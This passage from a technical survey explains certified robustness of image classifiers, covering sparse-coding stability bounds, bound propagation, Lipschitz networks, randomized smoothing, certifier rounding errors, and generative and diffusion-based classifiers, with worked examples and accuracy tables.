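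This makes it possible to apply the coherence condition to a network, with one improvement. Papyan and colleagues count the nonzero entries in each neighbourhood of the code instead of in the whole code, so a larger picture may have more of them. If every neighbourhood at layer $i$ has fewer than $\frac12(1 + 1/\mu_i)$ nonzero entries, the codes are unique. Suppose an adversary then adds a change of length $\nu$, and an ideal algorithm searches for codes that satisfy the whole model. With $k_j$ nonzero entries per neighbourhood at layer $j$, the error in the code at layer $i$ satisfies

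$$\|\hat\Gamma_i - \Gamma_i\|_2 \;\le\; \nu\, f_1 f_2 \cdots f_i , \qquad f_j = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1 - (2k_j - 1)\mu_j}} .$$

Every factor $f_j$ is larger than 2, so the bound more than doubles with every layer. With a coherence of 0.05 and five nonzero entries per neighbourhood, it grows by a factor of 2.7 per layer. After three layers the bound is about 20 times the original change, and after ten about 20,000 times. The change in a real network may be much smaller. Papyan and colleagues suggest that the growth may come from treating the noise as adversarial, and that an analysis of random noise might give a milder result.

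The theorems for the layer-by-layer estimate have stricter conditions. The number of nonzero entries allowed also depends on the ratio of the smallest nonzero entry to the largest, and on the error passed on from the layer before. If the coherence is 0.05, the nonzero entries lie between 0.5 and 1, and each neighbourhood of the first layer has three of them, then a change of length 0.01 in each patch of the picture can become an error of 0.19 in the first code. The theorems then allow the second layer only one nonzero entry per neighbourhood. Most of this error would occur even without an attack, because thresholding does not recover the codes exactly from a clean picture. These figures assume that thresholding leaves the surviving coefficients unshrunk. Shrinking them, as ReLU networks do, adds the threshold to the error.

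These theorems concern the codes, not the label. *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (Romano, Aberdam and colleagues, 2018) adds a linear classifier to the deepest code and bounds the size of perturbation that leaves the classifier's label unchanged. Its analysis favours a network that solves a Lasso problem at every layer over one that uses thresholding. The analysis assumes that the images follow the sparse model, the true dictionaries are known and the linear classifier is part of the process that defines the classes.

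Real photographs have no true dictionary, and Romano and colleagues state that their assumptions do not hold in their tests on MNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The Lasso version was more robust there too, but the attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to attacks that search over many steps. Sulam and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to satisfy or verify in practice. They instead use the encoder gap, which can be computed for each image, so their certificate applies to real images, unlike the layered theorems.

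The layered model places strong constraints on its filters. If $\Gamma_2$ has one nonzero entry, then $\Gamma_1$ is a multiple of one column of $D_2$, and this column must therefore be sparse. Arbitrary filters rarely satisfy these constraints, and *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling* (2017) shows that the filters must be trained for the model to contain any non-trivial signals. The same paper improves the stability bounds by projecting the picture onto the set of signals the model permits, which makes the codes at different layers consistent. *Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) proves uniqueness and stability for a more general family of layered models.

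Extending the encoder gap to convolutional dictionaries is not straightforward, because copies of a smooth filter one pixel apart are nearly identical, so the coherence is high. Sulam and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may become prohibitive in this setting and suggest defining the gap with local sparsity instead.

More recent work builds networks from the steps of a sparse-coding solver, an approach called unfolding. *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) studies such networks when they reconstruct signals from incomplete measurements rather than classify them. It bounds their average error on new data when an ℓ2 version of FGSM has altered the measurements. Because the bound covers only the average error under that one attack, it is not a certificate against every change of the same size.

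Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*, unfold a convolutional sparse coder and learn the sparsity coefficient, which corresponds to $\lambda$, during training. When inputs are corrupted, they readjust this coefficient without labels and leave the main weights unchanged. They report much better robustness to several kinds of perturbation on CIFAR and ImageNet. This robustness is empirical, and the $\lambda/2$ formula does not certify it, because the proof needs the exact Lasso solution and an unfolded network stops after a fixed number of steps. Sulam and colleagues compute the exact solution separately, once their solver has found which atoms are in use. An adaptive attack would also have to account for the readjustment, since the attacker's changes can influence the coefficient as well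 as the code.

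## Certificates for neural networks against small perturbations

The Lasso certificate applies only to a linear classifier that takes sparse codes as input. Three other methods certify neural networks without assuming that images have a sparse representation or any other structure. Bound propagation computes the range of scores a network can produce when its input varies within a box. Lipschitz networks limit how fast the scores can change at any input. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

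### Following a box through a network

Consider a network with two pixels and two ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad f = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5 .$$

The picture (0.6, 0.4) has a score of 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the network predicts the positive class. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.12. Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound on each quantity in turn. The first pixel lies between 0.48 and 0.72 and the second between 0.28 and 0.52, so $h_1$ lies between 0.76 and 1.24. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.04 and 0.44, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.44. The score is therefore at least 0.76 − 0.44 − 0.5 = −0.18. This bound is negative, so it doesn't certify the prediction.

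In fact no attack of this size works. The unit $h_1$ reaches 0.76 only if the first pixel is dark, and $h_2$ reaches 0.44 only if the same pixel is bright, so the two values cannot occur together. Interval arithmetic does not account for this, but an exact verifier does, by splitting the box into two cases. Where $x_1 \ge x_2$, the score equals $2x_2 - 0.5$, which is at least 0.06. Where $x_1 < x_2$, $h_2$ is zero and the score is above 0.46. The score is positive in both cases, so the prediction is safe.

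In exact verification of ReLU networks, the number of cases to check can double with every unit whose sign the bounds do not determine. The problem is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put the limit of exact methods at networks with about 100,000 activations.

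Replacing each undecided ReLU with a straight line that lies above it takes less computation. For inputs $z$ between −0.04 and 0.44, the ReLU never exceeds $0.917(z + 0.04)$. Substituting this for $h_2$ gives a score of at least $0.083x_1 + 1.917x_2 - 0.537$, whose minimum over the box is 0.04. This proves robustness without splitting, and the bound is only slightly below the true minimum of 0.06. In deep networks the bounds get looser with each layer, so bound propagation works best on networks whose training kept them tight.

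### Networks that cannot stretch distances

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For ℓ2 changes, a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and a ReLU's is 1. In the two-pixel network, the first layer stretches every change by $\sqrt2$ and the output weights (1, −1) have length $\sqrt2$. The score therefore moves by at most twice the ℓ2 size of the change, and the safe radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15. This radius is exact, because darkening the second pixel by 0.15 brings the score to zero.

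The product is usually far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first pixel and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the picture unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this waste because they preserve the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain them. The first is to add a training penalty that pulls each matrix towards orthogonality, but this does not guarantee that the matrix becomes orthogonal. The second is to use a formula that turns freely chosen numbers into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, any angle gives a rotation, so training can adjust the angle freely. The third is to start from an orthogonal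 matrix and use training steps that keep it orthogonal.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the third approach to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They also prove that a filter applied to one channel of an image, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1, which means it only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels by one place, with orthogonal matrices before and after the shift.

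With several classes, the certified ℓ2 radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2 L$, where $L$ is an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the full vector of scores. The factor $\sqrt2$ is needed because a perturbation can lower the winning score and raise another class's score at the same time.

A useful certificate needs a large margin as well as a small Lipschitz constant, so training must also enlarge the margins. Brau and colleagues show a standard network whose margin on one CIFAR-10 image is 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero. For a Lipschitz network, the certified radius on the same image is about 0.24.

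The main architectural restriction is on attention, the core operation of transformers. Attention multiplies functions of the input together, so its output can change arbitrarily fast and it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, including a transformer. It adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value and outputs the class that the base classifier returns most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed prediction cannot change under any alteration of ℓ2 size below

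$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. With two classes, or with $1 - p_A$ as a cautious value for $p_B$, this becomes $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that is consistent with the vote. All that is known is that a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$ falls in the region where the classifier outputs A. An attacker who moves the picture by $\delta$ moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical tests, shows which region of that share loses the most votes. It is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. Only the noise along $\delta$ then matters, and the share of votes for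 A after the move is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the numerical example, a change of size 1 leaves A with at least 63 per cent of the votes, and a change of size 1.16 can reduce its share to 50 per cent.

No larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, because the half-space classifier has the same shares and fails just beyond $R$. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. In the earlier two-pixel linear example, the input is 0.4 from the boundary. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the classifier keeps its label on 78.8 per cent of noisy copies, so the formula gives $0.5\,\Phi^{-1}(0.788) \approx 0.4$.

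Smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz constant. For any base classifier, the transformed vote share $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ times the size of the alteration.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses a sample. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies and compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, with failure probability $\alpha = 0.001$. They use this bound in the formula instead of the observed share.

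If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for A, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 1.14. If there are only 100 copies and 99 vote for A, the bound falls to 0.911 and the radius to 0.67. A smaller sample therefore gives a smaller radius at the same confidence. The confidence applies to each image separately, so a test of 10,000 images may produce up to ten false certificates on average.

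Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. The largest possible radius is therefore about $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000 copies and about $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000.

The theorem applies to the ideal vote, but a deployed system samples a limited number of copies and can abstain when the vote is close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may bring the vote near a tie and make the system abstain often. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained 12 per cent of the time with 100 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000.

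The base classifier must recognise noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't teach. One solution is to train it on them. Another is to pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and then apply an ordinary classifier. The theorem makes no assumption about the base classifier, so the certificate remains valid even if the denoiser works badly, although the vote will then be less decisive. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, note that the denoiser estimates the noise imperfectly, so its output differs from the images the classifier was trained on. They search for noise that makes this error as misleading as possible to the classifier, train the classifier on the results, and report higher certified accuracy.

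### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives percentages from recent papers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For smoothing, the clean accuracy is the certified accuracy at radius zero.

| Data | Change covered | Certified | Clean | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | 81.7 | 92.7 | LipNeXt, with generated training images |
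| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.28 | 68.6 | 92.7 | LipNeXt, with generated training images |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | 55.8 | 92.7 | LipNeXt, with generated training images |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 57.0 | 86.6 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25, pretrained networks |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.0 | 28.6 | 73.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5, pretrained networks |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 62.7 | 79.8 | Bound propagation (STAPS) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.3 | 52.0 | Bound propagation (SABR) |
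| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | 41.2 | 57.0 | LipNeXt, no generated images |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 64.4 | 74.4 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5, pretrained networks |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 52.4 | 74.4 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5, pretrained networks |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 22.4 | 41.0 | LipNeXt, no generated images |

The smoothing figures come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). The ℓ∞ figures come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai et al., 2025), which lists results for several existing training methods.

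Lipschitz networks benefit greatly from extra training data. The best LipNeXt model trained on CIFAR-10 alone has a clean accuracy of 85.0 per cent and certifies 73.2 per cent of images at radius 0.14. On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt, but the smoothing certificates are probabilistic and the smoothed networks were pretrained.

Some older smoothing results are higher than those in the table. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) denoises each noisy copy, adds a second, smaller dose of noise and averages the predictions of a classifier trained on noisy images. It reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 59.2 per cent at radius 0.5 and 43.6 per cent at radius 1. Its ImageNet figures need more caution because the paper gives 53.0 per cent at radius 1.5 but 48.2 per cent at radius 1. The best certified accuracy cannot rise with the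 radius, since every certificate at 1.5 is also a certificate at 1.

The best accuracy under attack is much higher than any of the certified ℓ∞ accuracies. Brau and colleagues put the empirical record on CIFAR-10 at 74 per cent for perturbations of ℓ∞ size 8/255, the benchmark's usual setting. The certified accuracy at that size is 35.3 per cent. The record network was trained on 300 million generated images.

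This gap comes mainly from training, not from loose proofs. Training produces a network simple enough to verify but much less accurate. The SABR network with a certified accuracy of 35.3 per cent has an accuracy of 35.7 per cent under attack, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.4 points. At 2/255, certified accuracy is 62.7 per cent and accuracy under attack is 65.9 per cent.

### What robustness costs in accuracy and time

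The classifier behind the ImageNet smoothing results correctly classifies 88.6 per cent of photographs without added noise, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). Smoothing lowers this to 74.4 per cent at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 56.0 per cent at $\sigma = 1$. More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. At $\sigma = 0.5$, with 10,000 noisy copies of each image, no certified radius can exceed 1.6, so certified accuracy at radius 2 is zero, compared with 24.0 per cent at $\sigma = 1$.

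Sun and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image. Because an attacker could then influence the choice, they also smooth the network that makes it. If the choice is certified up to one radius and the classification up to another, the smaller radius is valid for the whole system, and the two failure probabilities are added together.

At most radii, the adaptive method beats an earlier one that also adapts the noise, but it does worse than a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 at several radii. On CIFAR-10 it certifies 45.3 per cent at radius 0.5 and 34.2 per cent at 0.75, while the fixed $\sigma$ certifies 49.5 and 38.2. On ImageNet the fixed $\sigma$ also does better at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At radius 2, where that noise level can't certify anything, the adaptive method certifies 17.0 per cent.

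A Lipschitz certificate takes a single pass through the network. Certifying one ImageNet photograph by smoothing took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds in 2019. When smoothing uses a diffusion model, denoising takes most of the time. Zhang and colleagues needed 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 copies of one ImageNet photograph and 11 seconds to classify them. Predicting without a certificate is much faster, and took 0.15 seconds for 100 copies in the 2019 experiments.

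### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ changes

A change of $\varepsilon$ in each of $d$ pixel values has ℓ2 size $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. An ℓ2 certificate of radius $R$ therefore covers ℓ∞ changes up to $R/\sqrt d$. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that this conversion has produced state-of-the-art ℓ∞ results.

Using an ℓ2 certificate to cover ℓ∞ changes works tolerably on small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.43. The smoothed classifier in the table therefore certifies at least 57.0 per cent at 2/255. This is not far below the 62.7 per cent from bound propagation, and the smoothed classifier has higher clean accuracy. At 8/255 the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. The adaptive method of Sun and colleagues certifies 8.8 per cent at 1.75, compared with 35.3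 per cent from bound propagation. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers ℓ∞ changes of only 0.0026, about two thirds of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

Changing the noise distribution does not stop the certifiable ℓ∞ radius from shrinking as the number of input values, $d$, grows. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), Kumar, Levine and colleagues prove that, with independent noise on each value, the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ at a fixed noise level. Yang, Duan and colleagues reach a similar limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) for methods that use only the vote shares. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues prove that certifying a radius of $\varepsilon$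 for every base classifier requires noise on nearly every pixel that grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 and a 224 by 224 colour photograph, $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is about 12, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

Higher resolution does not always shrink the certified ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger pictures of the same scene remain recognisable under stronger noise. If a picture grows fourfold in each direction, averaging blocks of 16 pixels divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so $\sigma$ can be four times as large. The ℓ2 radius and $\sqrt d$ both grow fourfold, so their ratio, the ℓ∞ radius, stays the same. The limits are most restrictive when the extra pixels carry new detail that noise destroys.

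These limits concern certificates that treat the base classifier as a black box, so they do not apply to bound propagation, which uses the network's weights.

### When the computed radius is wrong

These theorems assume exact real arithmetic, but the programs that compute the certificates round their numbers. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 1/128 between 1 and 2. If one class scores 1.003 in exact arithmetic and another scores 1.000, bfloat16 stores both as 1, and the program cannot tell which score is higher.

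Small errors can also multiply through a network. If rounding leaves each of 32 supposedly orthogonal layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1.01, their product may be as high as 1.37, so a reported radius of 1 guarantees only 0.73. Hu and colleagues restore orthogonality after every pass through the training data. Brau and colleagues warn that with such methods, the constant's validity depends on the arithmetic throughout the pipeline, not only in the final certification step.

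A poor approximation of a layer's largest singular value can cause a larger error in the certificate than rounding. Many programs estimate this value by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the most stretched direction dominates. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. An estimate that approached from above would make the radius too small, which is safe. Suppose a layer doubles the first pixel and leaves the second unchanged. If the power method starts from (0.1, 1) and stops immediately, it estimates the largest singular value as 1.01 instead of 2, which nearly doubles the radius.

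Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, wrote a certifier with a machine-checked proof that it is sound. In the process, they found exploitable faults in the reference code of an established Lipschitz method. According to Brau and colleagues, in one demonstration that code certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

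On an easy task, a certifier can be sound without losing much accuracy. At radius 0.3 on MNIST, the verified certifier came within 0.3 percentage points of the best unverified figure, 95.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, its model was 30 points behind the most advanced ones, a gap that Tobler and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their simple, fully connected networks.

### A patch of 25 pixels

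A correct certificate covers only changes within its radius. A sticker of 5 by 5 pixels on a colour image alters 75 values, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If each value changes by the full range of 1, the ℓ2 size of the change is $\sqrt{75} \approx 8.7$. If each changes by only half the range, it is 4.3.

Every radius in the table is 1 or less. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet classifier certified 12 per cent of photographs at radius 3, with a clean accuracy of 44 per cent. Certifying a radius of 8.7 with 100,000 unanimous votes would require a $\sigma$ of about 2.3, more than twice the distance from black to white. An ℓ∞ certificate does not cover the patch either, because the patch can change a value by 1 and the certificates stop at 8/255. As with the Lasso certificate, the pixels that the patch leaves intact do not improve the guarantee. Certificates against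 patches therefore smooth by deleting regions of the image instead of adding noise.

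## Classifying by reconstruction with a generative network

SRC can reproduce a new image only as a weighted sum of training images. This works well for a still face under changing light but poorly for handwriting, because averaging two sevens that slant differently gives an image with two faint strokes, unlike any handwritten seven. A generative network avoids this problem by turning a short list of numbers into an image through many nonlinear layers, which are trained so that the outputs resemble the training images. The classifier can then work much as SRC does, fitting each class's model to the input and choosing the class whose model reproduces it best.

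Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, built such a classifier and called it analysis by synthesis (ABS). They train one variational autoencoder per digit. This is a pair of networks: an encoder that guesses a short code $z$ from a picture, and a decoder $G_c$ that turns a code into a picture of digit $c$. At test time ABS drops the encoder, because an attacker could fool it like any other network, and searches for the code directly. For each digit it tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Up to constants, the digit's score is the largest value the search finds for

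$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|x - G_c(z)\|_2^2 \;-\; \tfrac12\|z\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises unusual codes. The score approximates the logarithm of $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of the picture given the digit. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each digit given the picture. If all digits are equally common, and the picture is ten times as probable under "3" as under "8" and has negligible probability under the other digits, the probability of "3" is 10/11.

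Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between the digits' likelihoods, so a patch of random noise could get a confident label merely because "3" fits it slightly less badly than "8". ABS adds a small constant to every digit's exponentiated score, which makes the probabilities nearly equal when no digit fits.

### Half the difference between two distances

Suppose the closest 3 the network can generate is at ℓ2 distance $r$ from the picture, and the closest 8 is at distance $d$. Leaving aside the penalty on codes, changing the picture by a distance $\varepsilon$ can increase $r$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and reduce $d$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The 3 therefore still fits better if $\varepsilon$ is below $(d - r)/2$. With $r = 1$ and $d = 3$, the safe radius is 1. Schott and colleagues' bound includes the code penalties and takes the smallest radius over all rival digits. It averages 0.690 over the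 MNIST test images, compared with 0.48 for an earlier network with a guarantee.

The bound assumes that the search finds the closest 8. If it stops at an 8 at distance 3 when another lies at distance 2, the true radius is 0.5, half the reported one. Missing the closest 3 is safe because it only makes the bound smaller. Schott and colleagues argue that the search is reliable because the codes have few dimensions and the decoder is smooth, and different random seeds gave almost the same average. The figure is therefore a credible estimate but not a strict certificate.

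The search also makes attacks harder, because an attacker cannot compute gradients through the classifier. Schott and colleagues therefore estimated gradients numerically, transferred attacks from other networks and ran attacks that use only the predicted label. They also designed an attack for ABS that finds the best-scoring rival digit, moves the picture one per cent of the way towards that digit's reconstruction, and repeats until the label changes. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model still classified correctly after the strongest attack found for each image, as of 2018.

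| Model | Unaltered | ℓ2 up to 1.5 | ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | Any 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Network trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| ABS with pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

ABS does poorly against ℓ∞ changes, but a change of 0.3 at all 784 pixels has an ℓ2 length of 8.4, far more than the 1.5 in the neighbouring column. Rounding each pixel to black or white helps because a change of 0.3 can't move a fully black or white pixel past the midpoint. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that the version with rounding doesn't apply to colour images.

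The median successful ℓ2 attack on ABS had length 2.3, more than three times the average bound. Weak attacks may explain some of that gap. The attack designed for ABS left accuracy at 85 per cent when used alone, making it slightly weaker than two general-purpose attacks. Schott and colleagues concede that the missing gradients may have given their model an unfair advantage.

ABS didn't work well on natural images, and a preliminary version reached only 54 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) reports white-box attacks on other generative classifiers on the same dataset. Its best variant classified 57.6 per cent of images correctly at attack size 0.01, 24.1 per cent at 0.10 and 22.6 per cent at 0.20. Doubling the attack size from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so the attack probably missed perturbations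 that would have fooled the classifier, and these figures may overstate its robustness.

### Denoising error as a score

Diffusion models generate natural images much better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, study a classifier built from a diffusion model that takes a class name as an extra input. The classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to the picture $x$, which gives $x_t$. The network then receives $x_t$ and a class name $y$ and returns an estimate $h(x_t, \sigma_t, y)$ of the clean picture. The wrong name should lead it to fill in wrong details, so the right class should have the smallest error. The score is

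$$s_y(x) = -\frac{1}{DT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, \mathbb{E}\,\|h(x_t,\sigma_t,y) - x\|_2^2 ,$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values, $T$ the number of noise levels and $w_t$ the weight on each level. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over random noise.

For one choice of weights, the sum without the division by $DT$ is, up to a constant, a lower bound on $\log p(x \mid y)$, and Bayes' rule turns it into class probabilities. With those weights, the classifier was right on only 44.5 per cent of 512 CIFAR-10 test images, against 94.9 per cent with the weights used to train the diffusion model. The more accurate classifier therefore applies the formula from Bayes' rule to a score that is not a real bound on the probability.

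Chen and colleagues prove that each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$\left(\sqrt{2/\pi} + 2/\sqrt{D}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{w_1}{\sigma_1} + \frac{w_2}{\sigma_2} + \cdots + \frac{w_T}{\sigma_T}\right).$$

The network $h$ can be arbitrarily steep, so the proof avoids differentiating it. Moving $x$ moves the cloud of noisy pictures around it, but the network's output at any fixed noisy picture stays the same. The first part of the score's slope therefore comes from the Gaussian density, whose slope is known. Pixel values and network outputs lie between 0 and 1, which caps the squared error that the density multiplies. The second part arises because $x$ is also the target that the reconstruction is compared with. (Direct differentiation gives this part without the division by $\sigma_t$. For CIFAR-10, slack in the first part covers the difference at noise levels up to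 about 12.)

A safe radius is the gap between two scores divided by twice this constant. For a single noise level of 1 with weight 1, the constant is about 0.83 on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 values. If the average squared error is 0.020 for "cat" and 0.025 for "dog", the radius is 0.005/1.66, or 0.003. The bound is this small because it must hold even for networks whose error varies over the full range from 0 to 1.

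Chen and colleagues calculate that their formula cannot certify a radius above about 0.39, even when the winning class has probability 1. The average radii they measured are 0.0002 with the original weights, 0.009 with equal weights, and 0.156 when the score ignores all noise levels up to 0.5. Ignoring those levels makes the proof easier, but Chen and colleagues warn that it may reduce the classifier's actual robustness, because the network then receives only very noisy pictures. They also searched for points where the class probabilities change steeply and found no slope above 0.02 on the CIFAR-10 test set. Such a search can miss the steepest point, but the classifier may well be far more stable than the theorem guarantees.

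### Smoothing the diffusion classifier

To certify larger radii, Chen and colleagues combine the classifier with randomized smoothing, which requires it to classify noisy copies of the picture. Their best version first denoises a copy once without a class name. It then adds more noise to the copy, denoises the result under each class name, and picks the class whose reconstructions are closest to the first denoised picture. The usual smoothing formula then computes the radius from the votes over 10,000 copies.

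The table compares its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of DensePure, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. DensePure denoises each copy several times, passes the results to an ordinary classifier and takes a majority vote.

| ℓ2 radius | Noised diffusion classifier | DensePure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 37.4% |

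These figures come from 512 test images. If the two samples were independent, the lead of 6.1 points at radius 0.5 would be about two standard errors, and the lead at 0.75 only 1.3 standard errors. The comparison also puts the new method at a disadvantage, because it used a tenth as many noisy copies and no extra training data, while DensePure used a classifier trained on additional images. At radius 1, Zhang and colleagues reported 43.6 per cent for DiffSmooth, which is higher than the figure for either method.

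Certification takes a very large amount of computation, because each score is an average over many passes through the network and smoothing repeats those passes for every noisy copy of the picture. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the product of 10,000 copies, 1,000 noise levels and 10 classes is $10^8$ network evaluations, although the paper gives $10^9$. For ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, Chen and colleagues used only 1,000 copies and discarded unlikely classes early, but certifying one photograph still took about 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours, on a single graphics card. The method certified 38.3 per cent of these photographs at radius 0.5.

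Chen and colleagues recommend the original classifier over the noised ones for practical use because they expect it to be more robust. However, the certificates in the table do not apply to the original classifier, which has only the direct certificate, averaging 0.156 at best.

### A stable score can be wrong

The Lipschitz theorem requires bounded pixel values, bounded outputs and some smoothness. It does not assume that the diffusion model describes pictures well, so it holds equally for an untrained network. If someone swapped the names "cat" and "dog" in a trained model, every picture would keep the same certified radius, but every cat the model used to recognise would be classified as a dog. Certified accuracy does reflect such mistakes, but only because it is calculated using the labels of the test images.

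Wright and Ma's theorem guarantees that SRC recovers the clean picture even from very large errors, but only if the picture fits the theorem's sparse model. The diffusion certificate doesn't require that model, but it covers only small changes. It also doesn't identify the clean picture, because many different cat pictures can have a low denoising error under the label "cat".

### Cleaning the picture for an ordinary classifier

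Purification uses the generative model only to repair the input, and a separate classifier then chooses the label. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds enough noise to mask a small perturbation and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. In 2018, before DiffPure, Schott and colleagues objected that this kind of defence leaves the classifier as vulnerable as before, so an attacker only has to find a change that survives the cleaning.

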